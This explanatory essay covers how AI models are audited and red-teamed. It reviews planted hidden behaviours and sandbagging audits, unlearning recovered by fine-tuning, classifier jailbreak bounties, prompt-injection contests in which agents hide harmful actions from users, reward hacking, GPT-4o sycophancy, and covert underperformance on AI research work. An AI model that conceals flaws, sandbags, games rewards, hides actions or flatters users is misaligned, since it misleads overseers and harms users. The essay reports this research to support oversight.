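Researchers planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. The behaviours included constant flattery, invented citations about AI safety and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. For each behaviour, the researchers trained some models on documents describing it and others on conversations demonstrating it. They then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the models not to confess. Combining the two kinds of training data with the two methods produced four versions of each behaviour, for a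 total of 56 models.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most configurations it also had one extra tool. At the end of each audit it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. They ran 16 audits of each model in each of 13 configurations.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The three best tools raised this to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%, and none of them examined the model's internals. With each tool, a second AI model wrote a varied set of prompts in formats that an ordinary chat page does not allow. When the agent had to write such prompts itself, its success rate was no higher than with chat alone, partly because it often ignored the tool. Varied and persistent questioning seems to have mattered as much as the extra permissions, which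 gives some support for having many different testers.

Tools that read or altered activations did worse. On models trained from documents with the weaker concealment method, the agent's success rate averaged 46.9% across five such tools, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models trained from conversations with the same method, the tools made almost no difference (34.4% compared with 33.5%). On models trained with the stronger method, the agent's success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with the tools than with chat alone. One tool, which altered activations to make the model more honest, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. The altered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false admissions.

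These results suggest that seeing inside a model does not reliably help an auditor. Nearly every approach failed on the hardest models, which were trained from conversations with the stronger concealment method. Nine of 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

The auditing agent was part of the problem. For a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder picked out features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a strong clue, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. A human specialist might have done better. Three of the tools also read activations only from 50 generic prompts, so they were unlikely to reveal behaviour that appears only in particular settings.

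Access to a model's internals made some flaws much easier to find than chat alone. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The agent identified this flaw in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. Two of the prompt-writing tools found it in 15 of 16 without access to the internals. If those rates were exact, a 95% chance of finding the flaw would require 47 independent audits with chat alone, but only five with the autoencoder. The 47 audits would also produce 470 guesses, and someone would have to work out which was right.

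Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with a different test in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. When the model was asked directly about the secret, the best black-box methods let a small AI auditor guess it more than 90% of the time in two of three settings. White-box methods usually helped too, but less. In the third setting, which involved a secret word, none of the methods did well on direct questions.

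How much a white-box tool helps can even depend on the subject of the flaw. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of models with biases planted in a clinical setting. All three white-box methods helped uncover racial bias, but one of them, steering the model's activations, lowered the recovery score for age bias by 0.21.

In these experiments, "black-box" access includes things a member of the public cannot do. The most successful methods only send and read text, but they need control over the format of the exchange. A developer could give outside testers that control without showing them any weights, but could not safely give it to everyone, because some of these methods also help people get past a model's refusals.

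### Retraining a model to see what it can do

The evidence for deeper access is stronger for finding out the worst a model could do than for finding out what it tends to do. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied 65 models from which researchers had tried to remove dangerous knowledge of biology, a process called unlearning. They made 64 of these by applying eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saving eight versions from each. The other came from earlier work.

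They then tried to recover the knowledge in 11 ways. Five changed only the input. The other six tampered with the model itself, by altering its activations or weights. Success meant a higher score on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, on which the original model scored 0.70. These are the scores for the best version produced by five of the methods:

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After the best input attack | After the best tampering attack |
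|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Erasure of language memory | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Random misdirection | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| PullBack and proJect | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

An auditor who could only change the input would have concluded that representation rerouting had removed nearly all the knowledge, but tampering brought most of it back. The only method in the table that resisted tampering had damaged the model so badly that it often had trouble producing fluent text.

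For each model, Che and colleagues compared the better of two kinds of fine-tuning with the best of the five input attacks. Fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the attack for 64 of the 65 models. They repeated the comparison with an attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept private from most of the team, and fine-tuning did as well or better for 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning can therefore give a cautious estimate of what an unknown future input might draw out. It took at most 16 training steps on at most 128 examples, which seems too little to have taught the models so much biology from scratch.

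Tampering tests also improved predictions of how well a model would withstand the strongest input attack. With four predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results rose from 0.77 using input attacks alone to 0.83 with tampering tests included. In a smaller test on nine models tuned to refuse or comply with harmful requests, fine-tuning again tended to be more effective than input attacks, but the sample was too small to establish a reliable correlation.

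All the models came from one small Llama model, so the figures may not carry over to frontier models. A cautious estimate can also be too cautious for a hosted model, because people who use it through a chat page cannot retrain it.

Human auditors who may retrain a model still have to find time to do it and interpret the results. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute, with partners at FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. A second team of three or four people had to identify those two.

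In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could question the models and read their activations, but not train them. They classified one of the five models correctly. They were over 90% confident that all three harmless models were sandbagging, and the only model they recommended deploying was a sandbagger. Simple classifiers that read activations had correctly flagged that model, but the classifiers had also given false alarms elsewhere, so the auditors did not rely on them.

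In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They caught the sandbagger they had missed and stopped suspecting one harmless model. But they also stopped suspecting the other sandbagger, which they had identified correctly, so their score rose only from one to two out of five. Taylor and colleagues later found that a single correct worked example from the relevant test restored full performance in both sandbaggers. The auditors had run out of time to try this on every test. The technique also improved some harmless models, so a jump in performance did not prove sandbagging.

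The same people continued with the same models in the second phase, so the effect of access can't be separated from the effect of time. With one team and five models, the change from one to two could easily be due to chance. The experiment is more useful for showing how auditors can go wrong when there is a penalty for false alarms. *AuditBench* had no such penalty, and its agent could make nine wrong guesses and still succeed.

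### Knowing where to look

Lamerton and Roger gave their auditors no access to the models' internals and varied how much the auditors knew. They trained Qwen models of three sizes to favour one politician. When a user showed extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act. Otherwise they behaved normally. In new conversations where the user showed such views, the models encouraged action about 70% of the time.

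The researchers tried five fixed black-box techniques, with 30 attempts for each model at each level of knowledge. Auditors detected nothing when they knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty, or when they also knew what kind of conversation would trigger it. When they knew which politician the model favoured, the best technique succeeded in 7 to 17% of attempts, depending on the model, and most of the others did worse. Even with full knowledge, the results of automated audits were hard to interpret, because the smallest model had produced similar replies in 70% of audits before it was trained to have a secret loyalty.

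Inspecting the training data worked better. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated samples of the training conversations for anything concerning, and the planted examples stood out even when they made up a small share of the data, though less clearly as the share fell. This result supports Casper and colleagues' case for outside-the-box access more than their case for white-box access. *AI Integrity* (2026), which calls black-box testing inadequate for finding hidden loyalties, also recommends combining white-box tests with audits of training data.

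Public use would probably trigger a loyalty like this, because a large public includes people with such extreme views. But those people would have the least reason to complain about a model that agrees with them, and everyone else would see a normal assistant. A vetted auditor who could search the training data would not have to wait for one of those users to report the behavior.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

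The relevance of all these results depends on how closely a planted flaw resembles one that arises during ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's internal representations. A flaw from ordinary training might be more spread out and harder to find.

This problem affects white-box tools especially. In an early draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained some of their models on little besides the secret, which left such strong traces in the activations that white-box methods looked unrealistically effective on the secret-word model. They corrected this by mixing in at least ten times as much unrelated conversation. If other planted flaws leave similar traces, even the modest results for white-box tools in *AuditBench* may overstate how well they work.

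Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. In most of these experiments, the researchers trained the model to hide its flaw, and a model with an accidental flaw would not have had this training. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that decided for itself to underperform might reveal this in its written reasoning, whereas theirs had no need to reason about it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether the benefits of interpretability tools measured on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

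The experiments also did not include any group resembling the general public. Their auditors were small teams of specialists or repeated runs of one AI model, which approach problems in similar ways. No published experiment appears to have given the same model to a large public crowd and to a few auditors with deep access, then compared what they found.

Such an experiment is feasible. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their 56 models, and Taylor and colleagues have put a playable demonstration of their game online. A fair comparison would need one model with several different kinds of flaws, including some that appear only in a particular trade or language. It would also have to count false alarms, measure the work of sorting through reports, and let people in the crowd use the model for their own purposes.

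## Open contests and bug bounties

Contests and bug bounties let large numbers of people test commercial models, although participants are trying to break the model rather than use it normally. In a red-teaming contest, organisers invite people to make a model misbehave and rank them by their successes. In a bug bounty, a developer pays outsiders who report the kinds of flaws it has specified.

### DEF CON 2023

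In August 2023, leading AI companies let visitors to DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, attack their language models. In the White House article *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, Mislove (2023) called it the first public assessment of its kind. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people tested eight models on 21 topics, including misinformation and cybersecurity. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*, the participants included 220 community college students, and the organisers also brought in people from organisations that usually have no part in a technology's early stages.

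The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, list 17,469 conversations averaging 9.4 messages each. That is about eight conversations per person, so the event drew on a wide range of people but gave few of them time to pursue a difficult idea.

These counts came out within weeks, but the findings took until about April 2024, some eight months after the event, when *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024) covered them. By then, customers could not assume that a flaw from the previous summer was still there. The researchers at Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that helped run the event, called their report preliminary and cautioned that public red teaming could not replace other measures. People from Cohere and Google, which both develop language models, also helped write the report. According to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village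 Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*, the team described its analysis as independent but sent the report to corporate, government and civil society partners for review before publishing it.

### Two attempts to break Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that check user messages and model responses, and block material that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic tested them first with invited participants and then with anyone who wanted to try. Both times, it was looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a subject. A universal jailbreak is far more dangerous than a trick that works once, because a novice trying to make a weapon would need many correct answers in a row.

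*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the invited bounty, which Anthropic ran through the bug-bounty company HackerOne. Anthropic's 2025 web post about the same work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, gives the results of the open demonstration that followed in February 2025.

| | Invited bounty | Open demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 183 active participants, of 405 invited | 339 participants |
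| Length | Two months | One week |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours |
| Task | Ten questions on all four kinds of weapon | Eight questions on chemical weapons |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |
| Payments | $95,000 | $55,000 |

About 800 people applied for the bounty, and Anthropic chose those with experience, free time and a record of ethical judgement. They submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions, even counting answers with only half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. When answers had to match the unguarded model's detail, no report contained more than five, and the most successful participant got six across all their reports. The bounty rewarded partial success, so Anthropic still paid out $95,000.

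One report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to a mistake in its own set-up, which let some text through after the filter had flagged it. A test of the filter alone would have missed this. Sharma and colleagues also found that the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading. The answers in these reports contained less useful information than their scores implied, so a high contest score can exaggerate the danger.

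Nobody passed all eight levels of the open demonstration in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and that another was a borderline case. The reported total of 339 participants may be too low, because a chart in the post gives the same figure for those who passed the first level.

Openness may not be why the open crowd succeeded, because other conditions had changed since the bounty. The prototype filters in the bounty would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made them impractical as a product. Anthropic then reworked the system so that it added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. The questions also changed. Participants in the demonstration could have an automatic grader score an answer immediately, whereas most of those in the bounty got feedback on one submission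 and a single retry. The prizes differed too, and Anthropic did not announce the demonstration's prizes until the third day.

The result could also be due to chance. The demonstration accounted for 44% of the combined hours. If the two systems were equally hard to break and a universal jailbreak was equally likely to be found in any hour of work, a single discovery would have come from the demonstration 44% of the time. One success against none is therefore very little evidence about who should be allowed to test.

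Anthropic also tested the reworked filters against 10,000 machine-generated attacks, of which 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% when the model had no filters. Sharma and colleagues reported that no method in these tests got the model to answer all ten of their questions. Within a week of the demonstration's opening, a participant had found a method that got the model to answer all eight questions used there. The two sets of questions differed, but the result suggests that a crowd can find attacks that a developer's automated tests do not include.

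Real attackers would have had a harder time. They would have no grader to tell them whether an answer was good enough and would have to find out by following its instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged throughout the demonstration. On its real service, it could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered the filters and update them when someone found a weakness.

### Who can enter a bounty and what it covers

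After the demonstration, Anthropic returned to invited testers. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced rewards of up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an updated, unreleased filter. Experienced red teamers could apply, and Anthropic said it was limiting numbers so that it could respond to submissions promptly. When the programme ended in May 2025, Anthropic moved the participants to a new one for Claude Opus 4, also invitation-only.

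Invited testers, unlike the public, can attack the safeguards before anyone depends on them. In return, the developer decides what counts as a finding. This bounty covered universal jailbreaks that could enable misuse involving weapons, so a tester who noticed that Claude misjudged drug doses or flattered depressed users would have earned nothing. Anthropic also began accepting reports from people outside the programme, but only of universal jailbreaks that were circulating on social media and other public forums and that drew out information related to biological threats.

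Entrants have permission to attack the system. Someone who attacks the ordinary product has to rely on its terms of service or on a safe harbour, which is a developer's promise not to sue or suspend people who test its model in good faith.

Anthropic has kept using this arrangement for newer filters. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank HackerOne for supporting their human red teaming. They also thank British and American government testers for attacking various versions of the system.

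### Gray Swan's contests

Gray Swan, a security company founded in 2023 by two Carnegie Mellon professors, Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, runs the largest contests. On its website, the Arena, people attack models from many developers for prize money. In the first contest, in autumn 2024, 631 participants made about 100,000 attempts on 25 models for $40,000 in prizes, according to Gray Swan (2024).

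Gray Swan's contests are open to the public, but participants must be at least 18 and cannot be in Russia, North Korea, Iran, Syria or Cuba. The rules forbid automated tools, so the results show what people can do by hand. Participants also may not share a jailbreak until Gray Swan has awarded all the prizes, unless a contest's own rules differ.

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a contest on AI agents, models that can use software tools such as email or a payment system. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the other sponsors. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 agents to break their own rules, across 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every agent failed at least once on every type of behaviour the contest targeted. The prizes came to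 $171,800, or less than $3 for each success.

The contest also limited the harm from misuse. The agents worked in simulated environments, so an attacker who obtained another patient's records got invented ones. Participants did not know which model they were attacking, and several of the models were not yet on the market. Developers therefore let the public test unreleased frontier models, which people often assume only a few specialists can do safely. A sandbox works well for testing whether an agent will misuse a payment tool. It offers less protection when the answer itself is dangerous, because accurate instructions for making a weapon also work outside the simulation.

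The agents look more vulnerable when successes are counted per session rather than per attempt. Participants succeeded in 3.4% of all attempts, but the paper's average success rate per session was 12.7%. Indirect prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that the agent reads while it works, such as a web page, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% when participants addressed the agent directly.

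### When an attack on one model works on another

The contest suggests that models share many weaknesses, so testers may be able to learn something about a new model without access to it. The organisers took successful attacks on one model and tried them on the others. Attacks that had beaten the more resistant models tended to work on the weaker ones too, and models from the same developer often had similar flaws. Zou (2025) reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the Arena, that between 15 and 50% of attacks carried over to other models.

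The organisers then selected 4,700 attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. One attack per behaviour made the models break their rules on 20 to 60% of the behaviours. With ten attacks per behaviour, the figure was close to 100% for most models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. The attacks were chosen because they had already worked, so high rates are to be expected, but the results show that people testing last year's public models can find weaknesses in models they have never used.

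This helps outsiders who lack access to the newest model, whether they want to test safeguards or cause harm. Publishing a successful attack on one company's model may expose several others. The organisers planned to keep their leaderboard private, partly to prevent such misuse and partly to stop developers from tuning their models to known attacks.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Arena contest with a stricter test of success. In 32 of its 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action without revealing it in its final message to the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

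A large crowd produced the evidence, but only developers and governments could examine most of it. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on the open-weight ones, and the British and American government institutes received everything. The public received the testing software and 95 attacks on Qwen, an openly available model, none of which had worked on any closed model.

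Successes in this contest rose in step with attempts until the end. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so the same idea in different wording counted as a new success each time. The steady rise could therefore reflect a small number of underlying weaknesses rather than a large supply of flaws still to be found. Dziemian and colleagues also found that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

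The newest round had a similar pattern. In November 2026, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages in a contest called Hazard Hunt and broke a model 157,308 times. Only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, succeeded at least once. The share of attempts that broke a model ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A vetted programme would need far fewer people if it could identify the successful quarter in advance, but an open contest is one way to find them. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* describes a 23-year-old security engineer at a games company who began breaking models for fun. In almost a year he entered more than 1,000 challenges and earned $10,000.

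### From contest to public scoreboard

Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to publish safety results for many models in one place. The tracker has 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan draws on attacks from its contests to test new models, so the public helps test models it has not yet seen.

The misuse benchmarks measure how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra failed on 1.4% of requests for help with chemical weapons and 2.9% of those for biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the figures were 5.7% and 6.2%. An attacker who kept trying would be more likely to succeed. If attempts were independent, a 1.4% chance per attempt would become a 76% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, although a developer that watched its traffic might close the account first. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide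 Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against both kinds of weapon did weaken under sustained pressure.

The gaps between models were much wider for prompt injection. Within 15 attacks, testers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. A business choosing between them would find it hard to make this comparison from the developers' own reports, which may use different attacks and numbers of attempts.

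Gray Swan keeps the benchmark questions private to keep them out of training data, which means that readers have to trust its scoring. The company also has close ties to the developers it scores. Gray Swan (2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its services. Kolter, its chief scientist, also chairs the OpenAI committee that can halt the release of an unsafe model, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*. Gray Swan told reporters that it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. The results give some support to this claim, since Gray Swan developed 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia but ranked an Nvidia model last for prompt injection. That ranking does not settle concerns about its ties to OpenAI, whose models did well.

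### Automated attackers

Developers may soon need crowds less for this kind of work. OpenAI has trained a model, GPT-Red, to attack its other models. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that OpenAI rebuilt the contest that Dziemian and colleagues had run and set GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 in scenarios not included in its training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them. Human red teamers succeeded in 13%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*.

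Both figures come from OpenAI and depend on how much effort went into each scenario. GPT-Red also cost far more than the contest. OpenAI trained it with as much computing power as some of the company's largest post-training runs, while the contestants worked by hand for a share of $40,000. Still, a developer can afford the expense, and OpenAI has used GPT-Red's attacks in training every release since GPT-5.3. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as the company's best model of four months earlier.

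OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that nobody can use it to attack other people's systems. Outsiders who want to check how well OpenAI's models resist attack therefore still need human testers or their own automated attackers. Gray Swan has built an automated attacker called Shade and trained it on what people did in the Arena. Contests may become more important as a source of attack ideas that automated tools can try on every new model than for the flaws they find directly.

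### What prizes leave out

To award a prize, an organiser needs a failure that judges can confirm quickly and in large numbers, such as an agent making a forbidden payment or an answer containing forbidden details. Jailbreaks and prompt injections suit this format, and contestants who want the money concentrate on them. Nobody would have won a prize in these contests for reporting GPT-4o's flattery or the GPT-5 models' calculator hacking, both of which happened without anyone attacking the model.

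Contests are also poor at revealing failures that develop slowly. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the attacker and the agent each had one turn, so the results do not cover an attacker who adapts to the agent's replies or a user who comes to depend on a chatbot over several months. The contestants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that real attackers seldom have. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often such attacks happen.

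For subtler failures, the tracker relies on tasks that Gray Swan's researchers set. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, one of the largest differences between models in the tracker. The researchers found this difference with 25 well-chosen scenarios and without crowdsourcing, but they had to suspect reward hacking before they could write the scenarios.

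Organisers can also offer prizes for flaws that are missing from the model card, the document in which a developer describes what its model is supposed to do and how well it does it. A later DEF CON contest did this. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*, by the winner of the prize for best single submission, explains that the organisers wanted major flaws in the model rather than one-off jailbreaks. Contestants could win by showing that the developer's account was wrong on any subject, which makes better use of a crowd's variety. Judging is slower, however, because one bad answer does not establish a general flaw.

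## What public use has revealed and enabled

Most people who run into a model's failures do so by accident, while trying to find information or write a working program. Their complaints have exposed faults that developers' own tests missed. Open access has also let other people use models to break into computer systems. Most of the evidence about both the faults and the misuse comes from developers, which limits how much it can prove.

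### Bing Chat's long conversations

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, starting with a limited preview. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* describes the preview as a test with "a select set of people in over 169 countries". This was a staged release, but the testers were far more varied than any team of evaluators.

In the first week of testing, 71% of users gave the new Bing a thumbs-up, according to Microsoft's findings quoted in a forum post, *Microsoft Reports on The Past 7-Days Testing the New Bing* (engine, 2023). Microsoft also found that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies the company had not intended. Microsoft thought very long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering.

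Within weeks, Microsoft had limited each conversation to six turns and added a counter showing how many remained. Microsoft could do this quickly because it did not have to change the model, only prevent the long conversations in which it failed. The limit also forced users with good reasons for longer conversations to start again.

A test that stops after five questions can't reveal a failure that starts at the fifteenth, however many times someone repeats it. People playing with a new chatbot have more reason to ask 15 questions in a row than testers of a search engine do. Still, a vetted group could probably have found the problem without special access if someone had told them to keep talking. In May, Microsoft (2023) called real-world testing in the preview critical to its success. The episode supports that claim, but it is better evidence for a large and varied preview than for opening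 a model to everyone at once.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

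OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested a new version of its model before launch. It ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. It also ran safety tests, which could block a launch but mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. Experienced staff talked to the model to see how it felt to use. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how two groups respond to two versions.

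The automated tests looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, although the company's published rules for its models explicitly discourage it and its staff had already been discussing the risk. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the favourable results and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

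Users' approval had also helped to cause the problem. OpenAI had added a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. It believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. People tend to rate agreeable answers highly, so the ratings pushed the model towards flattery, and the A/B test then measured whether users liked the result. Bing's 71% approval had been just as poor a guide to its behaviour in long sessions. In both cases, the approval figures did not reveal a fault that became obvious once people described what the model had written.

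OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The prompt change came about three days after the rollout began, and the restoration was complete about five days after. By then the update had reached a very large audience. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million.

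A small group could have found this fault, since OpenAI's own testers partly noticed it. But OpenAI had no procedure for giving their impressions any weight against quantitative results. It has since promised to let such impressions block a launch, test for sycophancy before every launch, and sometimes offer new versions first to users who volunteer.

However, outside evaluators would have needed an invitation, and OpenAI reserved external red teaming for frontier models and risky new products. It considered this update fairly subtle and saw no need to announce it. GPT-4o had already received five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in less than a year, so an evaluator who tested only the original release would have been studying a model that people no longer used.

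OpenAI also learned from public use how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of even a year earlier. Flattery does more damage in a conversation about whether to stop taking medication than in one about a spreadsheet. A vetted group can test how the model handles such conversations once it knows they are common, but it can't find out how common they are by talking to the model.

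### Three bugs in Anthropic's servers

The model itself was not at fault in the third case. Between August and early September 2025, three bugs in the systems that run Claude made some of its answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives the details:

| Fault | Models affected | Began | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | From 4 September, complete on the 18th |
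| Stray characters and coding errors appeared in answers | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 2 September |
| The software sometimes discarded the likeliest next token | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 25 or 26 August | 4 to 12 September |

At first, the routing fault affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work among servers unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes an earlier notice that described the fault as affecting "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Both descriptions can be true, but the later one gives a much better idea of how many customers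 noticed.

Anthropic had ordinary defences against this sort of thing. It ran benchmarks and safety tests, engineers made spot checks, and new software went to a small group of users before everyone else. The benchmarks missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. They were also noisy, and a rough calculation shows how much that matters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of $\delta$ in a success rate $p$, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about

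$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

answers from before the change and the same number from after it. Suppose that Claude normally solves half of some set of problems, and that misrouting lowers its success rate by 20 percentage points (an invented figure). When misrouting affects 0.8% of requests, the average falls by only 0.16 points, and the tester needs about 1.5 million answers on each side. At 16% of requests, the average falls by 3.2 points and about 3,800 answers are enough.

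Some users were better placed than the benchmarks to detect the fault. The routing was "sticky", so someone whose first request went to the wrong server was likely to stay there. On the same assumptions, that person would see the full 20-point drop, which takes only about 100 answers on each side of the comparison to detect. A programmer who uses the tool all day could see that many answers quickly, but wouldn't be scoring them.

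Even so, Anthropic was slow to fix the problem. Users began complaining in early August, but the company found it hard to tell their reports from the usual complaints and did not start investigating until late in the month. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, it still did not connect them with that day's change to its servers. Symptoms varied across users and platforms, and many users saw none. Anthropic's privacy rules also restrict when engineers can read customers' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. User reports therefore alerted the company to problems and could also give engineers examples to study.

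These faults arose after Sonnet 4 was released, so no earlier evaluation could have caught them. Examining a complete copy of the weights would not have revealed them either. Two of the three bugs did not affect customers who reached Claude through other companies' platforms. An outside evaluator could have caught the faults by repeating the same tests on the live service, and perhaps sooner with access to Anthropic's records of changes to its servers. Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on its live systems, but says it still needs users to report when answers get worse.

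### Hidden limits on AI research

In June 2026, the public objected to a deliberate choice by Anthropic. The company released Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June. It also gave selected partners the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5. A 319-page system card, the developer's report on a model's abilities, tests and risks, covered both.

The card disclosed that Fable 5 would deliberately give weaker help with certain work on frontier language models, such as designing specialised chips or building the systems that train large models, and that users would not be told. Anthropic could do this by altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's activations or applying a small amount of extra training. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll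 never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the card's original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced.

The limits could have affected much more than 0.03% of requests from the people concerned. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and those organisations used Claude no more than others did, the limits would have applied to about 30% of their requests. Organisations that build large models probably use Claude more than average, which would lower the share, but a researcher in the field could still have run into the limits often.

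Criticism began within hours. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling the policy "anti-science". Jeremy Howard of Fast AI, a non-profit research group, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was an excuse for monopoly. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, critics also worried that academics would be unable to benchmark the model or do research in the public interest.

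The worry about benchmarks also applies to public testing. Someone who measured Fable 5's skill at AI research could have recorded a low score without knowing that Anthropic had lowered the model's performance. Only selected partners could have checked this by putting the same questions to Mythos 5. Members of the public could have looked for subjects in which Fable 5 did worse than an older Claude model, but that comparison would not have shown why. People found out because Anthropic published the policy and somebody read the card closely.

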